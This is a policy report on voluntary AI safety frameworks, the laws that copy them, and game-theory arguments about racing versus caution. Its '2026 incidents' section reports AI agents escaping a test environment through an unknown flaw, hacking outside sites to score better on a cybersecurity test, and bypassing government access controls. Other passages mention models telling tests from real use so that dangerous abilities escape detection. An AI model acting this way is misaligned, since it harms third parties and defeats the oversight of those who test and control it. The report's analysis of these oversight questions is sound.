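# Voluntary AI safety frameworks: the arguments for and against relying on them

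## What voluntary safety frameworks are and why they are disputed

A safety framework is a set of rules that an AI company writes for itself and publishes, covering how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. These companies are frontier developers, the small group, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management of this kind was still voluntary.

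A few AI developers wrote the first voluntary safety frameworks in 2023 because governments had no settled rules for models that might help someone build a biological weapon. People have disagreed since then about whether these frameworks are a sound basis for public policy. A published rule gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. But the company can reword the rule, decides for itself whether it has complied, and earns its money from the models that the rule might hold back.

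### What a framework contains

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an early analysis, compared the first versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so its examples are out of date, but most of the framework components it identified reappear in the list of topics in a 2025 California statute.

A framework first lists the risks it covers, which are only catastrophic ones. These are usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act on their own, for instance by gathering money and computing power while avoiding shutdown. OpenAI at first also tracked persuasion, but Anthropic did not. Other company policies cover more ordinary harms, such as disinformation.

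For each risk, the company then sets a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. These thresholds are hard to define precisely. OpenAI's first "High" threshold for weapons depended partly on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training in a relevant field, and the Federation of American Scientists objected that reasonable people would disagree about what that meant. Anthropic (2023), which has kept a public log of its policy since the first version, had to clarify its threshold for AI research in April 2026 because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean either the overall pace of AI capabilities or the productivity of individual researchers, which are very different standards.

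Evaluations test where a model stands relative to a threshold. A model may perform badly because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. OpenAI therefore promised to train its models further toward the dangerous skill and test the enhanced versions. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its framework in October 2024, it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out abilities, such as having the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. More recently, models have increasingly been able to tell tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities could therefore escape detection before release.

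The safeguards are of two kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Deployment measures stop users from misusing the model after release. Some frameworks also contain rules for when to halt a model's release or development. Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, the company could not release a model to the public if it still scored above "medium" after safeguards, or develop it further if it still scored above "high".

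Under a voluntary framework, the company makes the decisions. Its staff run or commission the tests, and its leaders rule on the results. Anthropic has given outsiders a somewhat larger role since April 2026, though not a veto over releases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, can now request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

The company also amends the text. Anthropic had published eight versions of its policy by the end of May 2026, with changes ranging from an edited footnote to a complete rewrite. Even the footnote edit, made in May 2025, widened the class of company insiders that Anthropic's security standard did not require it to stop.

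### One commitment, from test to response

The core of most frameworks is the if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated threshold, the company will take a stated protective step. Weapons are the standard example. Anthropic's policy, as it stood from October 2024, worked roughly like this:

1. Before releasing a model, staff test whether it could substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.
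2. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must bring in what it calls ASL-3 safeguards (the letters stand for AI Safety Level).
3. For deployment, the company planned four layers: access rules matched to the type of user, automatic filters that read prompts and answers as they appear, slower monitoring that goes back over conversations, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, meaning tricks that talk a model out of its restrictions.
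4. For security, it planned among other things to end permanent access to the weights and require more than one person's approval for temporary access.

Tests rarely show conclusively that a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted because they could not show that the models were safe enough, even without proof that they were dangerous. That is a more cautious reading of "if" than the wording of a threshold requires.

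It can also be hard to tell whether a model has met the condition. Anthropic had a separate threshold, AI R&D-4, for models able to automate AI research. If a model crossed it, the company would have to set out the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It conceded in the same notice that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do when it launched the previous model. Supporters can correctly say that the company did more than its threshold required, and critics can correctly reply that it set the threshold, ran the test and judged the result itself.

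### Three things that people call voluntary

A good deal of confusion comes from using one word for three arrangements.

The company's own framework is a unilateral promise. Nobody else is a party to it, and the company can change or drop it.

A joint pledge is a text that several companies sign in front of a government. No single signatory can rewrite it, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. The best-known example is the set of commitments from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. AGORA's database of AI laws and policies includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A joint pledge can therefore lead to company frameworks, which is one reason people confuse the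 two.

When a framework is required, the law obliges the company to have one, publish it and follow it, but the content is still voluntary because the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. Someone who argues that "voluntary frameworks work" may be thinking of Anthropic's original policy, while someone who disagrees may be thinking of a one-page pledge from a White House ceremony. Neither claim has much bearing on a document that a state attorney general can enforce.

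As of December 2026, the legal position varies by place. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm alert, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. New York has adopted the same duty in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company breaks its own framework. That law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers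 of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. These duties apply whether or not a developer signs the accompanying Code of Practice, under which signatories write a safety framework. In all three places, the company still largely decides what level of danger is unacceptable.

### How the arrangement grew

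- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make a joint pledge to the Biden White House. They promise, among other things, security testing before release, partly by independent experts. The text is in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with help from ARC Evals, a testing organization now known as METR. OpenAI follows in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.
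- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies, including Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China, make the Seoul commitments.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signs SB 53. The law firm alert Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. New York's governor signs a first version of the RAISE Act in December.
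- 24 February 2026: Anthropic replaces its policy with a third version, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a one-page accord with President Trump, who calls it "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported.

The press has called the last of these both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. This report calls it the "White House accord". It is a joint pledge of the kind made in 2023, and it came exactly a year after California made frameworks compulsory.

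### The incidents of 2026

Between those last two dates, an incident made the argument much less abstract. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not know which model was behind it. About a week later OpenAI said the agent was its own. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported that during a security test the agent found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get out of its test environment and reached the open internet. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, added that hundreds of agents had coordinated through a message board and hacked the outside company to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test.

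By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 rogue AI incidents, most of them from May or June. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company did not discover or disclose most of them until months later. In one, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In other incidents, OpenAI agents breached an Australian government site and tried to hack more sites.

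Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, but that count includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehavior. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the lab.

These cases sharpened the dispute over frameworks because they happened at OpenAI, which had had one since 2023. The Hugging Face breach came out of a cybersecurity test, the sort of activity that frameworks call for, and the company was slow to learn what several of its other agents had done. But OpenAI also published the cases and paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. In September it said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI reveals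 six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Leading AI executives called for a slowdown and for stronger regulation. Some people have read these events as a failure of self-regulation, and others as self-regulation in which the company noticed problems late but then acted.

### Who disagrees with whom

Safety advocates who support frameworks consider them a real improvement over having nothing. The Federation of American Scientists called them "net-positive" but said they cannot replace public policy. Other safety advocates, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also fear catastrophe but think no company should decide on its own to build systems that could cause one. They want governments to halt the work or at least license it. The companies generally present their own rules as a starting point, though they differ on how much should follow. Anthropic's chief executive,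 Dario Amodei, signed the White House accord but stressed that it was only "a start". Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and libertarians tend to worry less about companies' promises than about the laws those promises might lead to. Critics from AI ethics and accountability work object that frameworks limited to future catastrophes leave out the discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power that people already face.

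Much of this dispute is about law, and two of the ideas involved are easy to confuse. Forestalling means using voluntary action to head off a binding rule, which is a legal duty backed by a penalty. The Federation of American Scientists described early on how this works. Developers look careful, so lawmakers feel less urgency and never write the rule. Federal preemption means that federal law overrides US state laws, and it requires no voluntary action. The Trump administration has been pushing for preemption. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm alert DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

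The published frameworks would have forestalled legislation if California's legislators had decided in 2025 that they were good enough and let SB 53 die. If Congress passed a statute that displaced SB 53, that would be preemption, regardless of what the companies had promised. The two could also combine. If Congress displaced the state laws and relied on the White House accord in place of a federal equivalent, developers would again be bound only by promises that no court can enforce.

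## The case that frameworks set norms and improve competition

The most ambitious argument for a voluntary framework is that it changes how other companies behave. When one developer publishes a standard, the argument goes, customers, staff and governments start to expect the same of its rivals, and once the rivals comply, caution is less of a competitive disadvantage for everyone. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". When it launched its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, Anthropic hoped that other developers would introduce similar policies, and that these would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws.

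Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a fuller account of how this pressure spreads, focusing on recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because they know it for some responsible practice, which Amodei calls X. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down "that you chose Anthropic because of X", and reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. This is plausible, but Amodei runs Anthropic, which the account presents favorably, and doesn't name X, so outsiders can't check how often this has happened.

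METR, which introduced the idea of these policies, has the more modest hope that people will compare and criticize what companies have published. It keeps a public index for this purpose, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and warns readers not to take a listing as an endorsement. A strong commitment by one company also makes it harder for its rivals to justify not doing the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argued in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that once one developer has agreed to outside auditors, it is harder for the others to call this impractical.

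One argument for frameworks is that a developer loses less by being cautious when its rivals are cautious too. A developer that holds back a model for two months to fix its safeguards may lose customers to a rival that did not wait. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. Whether that is enough to make both wait depends on what each would gain or lose by waiting.

### A game with two developers

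Suppose two developers each decide whether to be cautious or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoff.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Each developer gets 4 if both are cautious and 2 if both race, so both prefer shared caution. It remains unclear what a developer gets by racing alone.

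Suppose two AI developers each choose between caution and racing. A developer's payoff is 4 if both are cautious, 3 if it races while its rival is cautious, 2 if both race, and 0 if it is cautious while its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. If *p* is the chance that the rival is cautious, the average payoff is 4*p* for caution and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for racing. Caution is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is 2/3 or higher. A developer that puts the chance at 50% will race, because racing averages 2.5 and caution averages 2. If a public standard raises that estimate to 80%, caution averages 3.2 and racing averages 2.8, so the developer becomes cautious without any change in its values or in the law. The standard has to be credible to have this effect, and the two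 sides disagree about whether an unenforced promise can be.

If the lone racer gets 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing earns 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from caution for every value of *p*. Even a developer certain that its rival will be cautious does better by racing, getting 5 instead of 4. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, and even a sincere published promise doesn't help.

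One game changes gradually into the other as the lone racer's payoff, *T*, rises. Caution is worthwhile only when *p* is at least 2/(6 − *T*). When *T* is 3.5, *p* must be at least 80%. When *T* is 4, *p* must be 100%, and above 4 no value of *p* is high enough.

This also shows what Amodei's recruits could do. If staff and customers desert a lone racer, reducing its payoff from 5 to 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If, in the stag hunt, they also reward a lone cautious developer, raising its payoff from 0 to 1, the required chance that the other developer is cautious drops from 2/3 to 1/2. The race to the top can therefore work without altruistic companies, as long as people outside them notice the difference between cautious and racing developers and act on it.

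Caution is harder to sustain with more rivals. Each of the six companies in the White House accord has five. If one company racing is enough to remove the benefit of caution for the rest, and the companies decide independently, each rival must be about 92% likely to be cautious for the chance that all five are cautious to reach 2/3.

### What decides between the two games

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) developed a more realistic version in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two profit-seeking firms each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full-speed development. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Widening the gap never lowers that risk and may raise it.

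When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Each firm's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so a public standard could matter.

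In their model, two tied firms that are level with safety research do at least as well pacing together as racing together if the effective rate of disaster is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth in profits that they would give up. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. For example, if racing together would raise profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, the risk has to reach about 5% a year before pacing is worth it to them. That threshold is very high for a risk to the public because these firms count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily.

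Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. A framework that produces test results only when a model comes out does little about this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) offered a better remedy in September, proposing that outside evaluators have ongoing, employee-like access to the company, which would let them see training as well as finished models.

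Some facts about the current market point to the prisoner's dilemma. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described the companies as in an outright race for market share and investors' money, and observed that Anthropic, the company now asking for restraint, is winning it. Amodei wrote in his September essay that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If a lead in AI research helps a company extend that lead, a company gains more by racing while the others hold back.

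A company's position in the race may also matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development over an average of nine rounds. An unsafe move takes a player one and a half steps forward instead of one and always earns more in that round. The player who is ahead at the end wins a large prize, with some risk of a setback. Falling behind pushed players toward unsafe moves. This is more informative than the fact that they played unsafely at all, since the rules reward unsafe moves so heavily. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If companies behave like the players in the experiment, those that are behind will be the most tempted to cut corners.

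Other evidence fits the stag hunt better. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and that some other companies had adopted similar filters against biological weapons. A company probably gains few customers by dropping such a filter, and its reputation would suffer badly if somebody used its model to make a weapon. But Anthropic also said the safeguards it had once planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. Its example was a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. The research institute RAND describes that standard as "currently not possible".

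The developers therefore seem to be in a stag hunt over easy precautions and something closer to a prisoner's dilemma over slowing down. Anthropic's conduct fits this reading. Since February its policy has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In September the company committed by itself to embedded evaluators, while Amodei said that limiting the pace of development would need coordination across the industry, some of it with government support. A race to the top can plausibly get developers to adopt filters and evaluators, but it is much less likely to get them to pause.

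### How frameworks spread

Three developers had frameworks before the Seoul summit of May 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic counts it as a success for its own policy that the other two adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI adopted its framework within three months, but Google DeepMind's did not appear until 2024. Either company might have written one without Anthropic's example, since both faced the same questions about dangerous models.

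Three companies had safety frameworks before the Seoul commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to publish them. Four more joined later. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the commitments drew on the three existing frameworks. The text in AGORA gave signatories until the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, to publish.

Most of the growth came around that deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks in its December edition, the same number METR had counted in March. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. These counts suggest a rush in the first three months of the year and no growth in the next nine.

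Eight of the twenty signatories had not kept the promise by December 2025. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published no framework. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight.

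This pattern suggests that governments did more than the market to spread frameworks. If pressure from recruits and customers were steadily bringing slower companies along, a few more should have published frameworks after March 2025. Defenders can fairly reply that they always hoped to influence governments too, and that the officials in Seoul could ask for frameworks only because three companies had shown what one looked like. The test is hard to repeat now that California requires the largest developers to publish a framework.

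### What the later frameworks copied

Critics object that companies copied the form of the early frameworks and left out the strictness. METR's December 2025 comparison allows a rough check.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
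| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies included a way to change their own rules, but only seven said they would test in a way meant to reveal everything a model can do. Three of the frameworks, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, have no capability thresholds, so they lack the "if" of an if-then commitment. Cohere's deals mainly with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, rather than the catastrophic risks that the early frameworks addressed.

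Where companies set thresholds, they often used similar criteria. Anthropic's weapons threshold covered help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's covered help to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Their commitments to act on those thresholds differed. Amazon promised safeguards when its tests "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, which is weaker than acting when tests cannot rule it out. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues found similar wording in most of the twelve, including for decisions as serious as pausing development.

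They also found that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score three times the median. This counts strongly against the race-to-the-top argument, and the critics are mostly right about the text of the frameworks. Most companies had not adopted these practices, though each was public, feasible and already in use at a competitor. For instance, only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk.

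The opposite theory is that competition leads to a race to the bottom. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how most developers may prefer a low-risk approach, but competition pushes one of them to take more risk, which increases the pressure on the rest. If this happened with frameworks, the weakest published one would become the norm, since any company under criticism could point to a rival that had promised less. There are signs of this happening. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured their own risk relative to competitors.

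But the frameworks have not all dropped to the level of the weakest either. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), which METR did not list among the main risk areas of either Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework. The frameworks still differed widely, which neither theory predicts very well. The simplest explanation is that few people outside the companies read these documents closely enough to reward a strong one or punish a weak one.

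### The pledges of late 2026

The best recent evidence for the race to the top comes from embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them in mid-September 2026, and about two weeks later the White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force has since given the developers until 31 December to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to have independent compliance review committees. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline. These industry-wide steps quickly followed Anthropic's commitment, but its example may not have been the main cause, because OpenAI's runaway agents had alarmed the whole industry that summer.

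The newest pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles for AI, asks for much less. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, published it on 4 December 2026. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles grew out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September, followed by confidential talks. Participants included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that the principles tell developers to address "potential existential risks" and to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design". Constantin's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports another principle, that caution at the frontier is common sense.

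These companies' willingness to be associated with such a sentence is a sign of how far the norm has spread. But the sentence doesn't define a level of danger at which to stop, whereas the Seoul commitments asked each signatory to define one and publish it by a set date. The foundation says that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values. It is also unclear who has agreed to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, but the foundation's announcement mentions only participants.

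## Frameworks as drafts for later regulation

Lawmakers can copy a company's framework even if no rival does. The argument is that governments do not yet know enough to write good safety rules for advanced AI, so companies should try out thresholds, tests and safeguards, and the law can later require whatever works. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to define these policies and argue for them publicly, gave a full version of the argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), where he called the work "experimenting and prototyping".

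Karnofsky is an interested party. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) disclosed that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage, and Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy in February 2026. But companies may not like the paper's conclusion. Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to fail once large profits were at stake, and wanted the law to be stricter than the rules developers would choose for themselves.

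### Why companies would write the first draft

Regulators in older industries can measure the danger they regulate. The US nuclear regulator quantifies the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators ask for trials that measure specified effects on health. Nobody has comparable data on AI models that help terrorists make weapons, and good data may not exist until such models do. Karnofsky thought that a mature science of these risks could take decades to develop. Bengio and colleagues say this lack of evidence creates an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait.

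Companies can revise their drafts easily. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy next month, whereas each change to a statute means another political fight, perhaps with different people in power. Karnofsky compared the early frameworks to a "minimum viable product", the rough first version of an app that a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. On this view, critics who complained that the frameworks lacked rigor were asking too much of a first version, and it was more useful to ask how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they resolved the open questions they had listed.

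Part of the drafting is turning general worries into thresholds that can be tested. Many people worry that AI will help terrorists build biological weapons, but that worry is too vague to test a model against. In the 2024 primer, Karnofsky turned it into a threshold. The company must act if a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person probably has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. People can now debate each of those numbers, and testers know what to test for.

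The ideal test would give one group of novices the model and basic equipment, give another group only search engines and textbooks, and see which group produced a weapon. Since nobody can run that experiment, testers substitute a harmless organism or, more often, ask the model questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions probably can't do the real task, but passing them doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

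Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop and promote these policies, argued in 2023 that a published policy gives critics something specific to attack, and that if they can show where it fails to control a risk, they have a case for a stricter law.

In September 2024 Karnofsky outlined a timetable in which more companies would publish commitments over the next year or two and learn from carrying them out. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. Governments could then base regulation on the commitments that had proved practical, perhaps as soon as about two years from the start. But the EU published its safety chapter in July 2025 and California passed its law that September, before the standards and auditors were ready, so lawmakers were drawing on commitments that had barely been tried.

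### What each law took from the frameworks

In the opening findings of *SB 53* (2025), California's legislators credited the major developers with having "voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. They added that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public, and made the practice compulsory. The New York State Senate repeated this finding almost word for word. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, likewise describes company frameworks as a foundation for both state laws and the European rules.

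| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: safety chapter of the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taken from company frameworks** | A published document covering thresholds, safeguards, security of model weights and updates | The same topics | A written framework that the company carries out and updates |
| **Added** | A legal duty to comply; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | A legal duty to comply; incident reports within 72 hours; a state office that can make rules | An expectation that methods will often match the state of the art |
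| **Covers** | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | Companies that sign the Code and offer models with "systemic risk" |
| **Left to the company** | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Much of the judgment about which risks are acceptable |

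California had first considered a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm, as Lawfare recounts. Newsom then asked a group of experts for principles, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The law that the legislature then passed relies mostly on trust. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Developers must describe how they approach ten topics, including the use of outside testers, but the statute doesn't require them to hire any.

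Most of what California added were things that a company could not credibly provide for itself. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who tell the state about a catastrophic danger. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days. A developer that trains a large enough model but earns less than $500 million a year must publish basic information about each model and report serious incidents, but does not need a framework.

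New York started with its own text and then replaced much of it with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' framework requirements as identical. The wording differs slightly, though, because New York's developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which might give the state grounds to reject a vague document. New York set up a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers it oversees. A developer in California can propose its own reasonable schedule for the summaries on internal use, but in New York the office has to agree to it. New York left out California's whistleblower protections.

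The EU's Code of Practice requires more. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers who do not sign it must show compliance with the AI Act another way. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks at an acceptable level. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they also accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Several companies had reasoned similarly about biological weapons in 2025.

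METR helped Anthropic with the first company policy, and in November 2025 it published a sample framework marked up to show which parts came from the European rules (METR, 2025). The sample includes standards for scientific validity, open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, and safety margins. But the passage of the Code that METR quotes calls for only a "high-level description" of a company's processes, so a signatory's framework could be much less detailed than METR's.

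### How good the experiment was

An experiment with rules teaches lawmakers something if companies try different rules, publish what happened, and let somebody compare the results.

The companies tried different rules. Anthropic and OpenAI at first tied particular safeguards to particular thresholds in advance, while Google DeepMind's first framework listed possible safeguards and left the company to choose among them case by case. Legislators can't tell from this record which design works better, because the three companies also had different models, staff and customers. The closest thing to a result is that Anthropic, according to Williams and Freund, now considers it "overly rigid" to specify safeguards for capability levels that are still far off.

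No one can judge the frameworks by whether a catastrophe happened, either. Suppose that each developer has a 2% chance of causing one in any year, and that a good framework cuts this to 1%. Twelve developers would have a 48% chance of going three years without a catastrophe if they lacked good frameworks, and a 70% chance if they had them. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the frameworks had helped, even if they had halved the risk. Lawmakers have to rely on narrower measures, such as how long a filter holds up against skilled attackers or how many legitimate requests it blocks.

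Anthropic has published the most useful findings of this smaller kind. In its February 2026 review, the company admitted that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

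Anthropic's change to one of its thresholds is the best evidence that Karnofsky was right to want companies to go first. Its old policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of one of the company's entry-level remote researchers. In 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a threshold for models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If California had written the old threshold into SB 53 in 2025, the legislature would soon have had to replace it, and until then developers and the state might have argued in court about what an entry-level researcher does.

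But Anthropic, which found the thresholds unworkable, was also the company they would have constrained. Crossing one could have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for the rewrite. An outsider can't easily tell how much of the problem was that the threshold was impossible to judge and how much was that Anthropic didn't want to admit crossing it. The finding would have been much more convincing if independent testers with the same access and no stake in the result had confirmed it.

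Other companies have published less. When Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier developer with a structured way of explaining why it went ahead with a model despite the remaining risk. OpenAI's incidents that summer were probably the most informative results anyone had produced, because they showed how agents escape from tests in practice. However, most became public months late.

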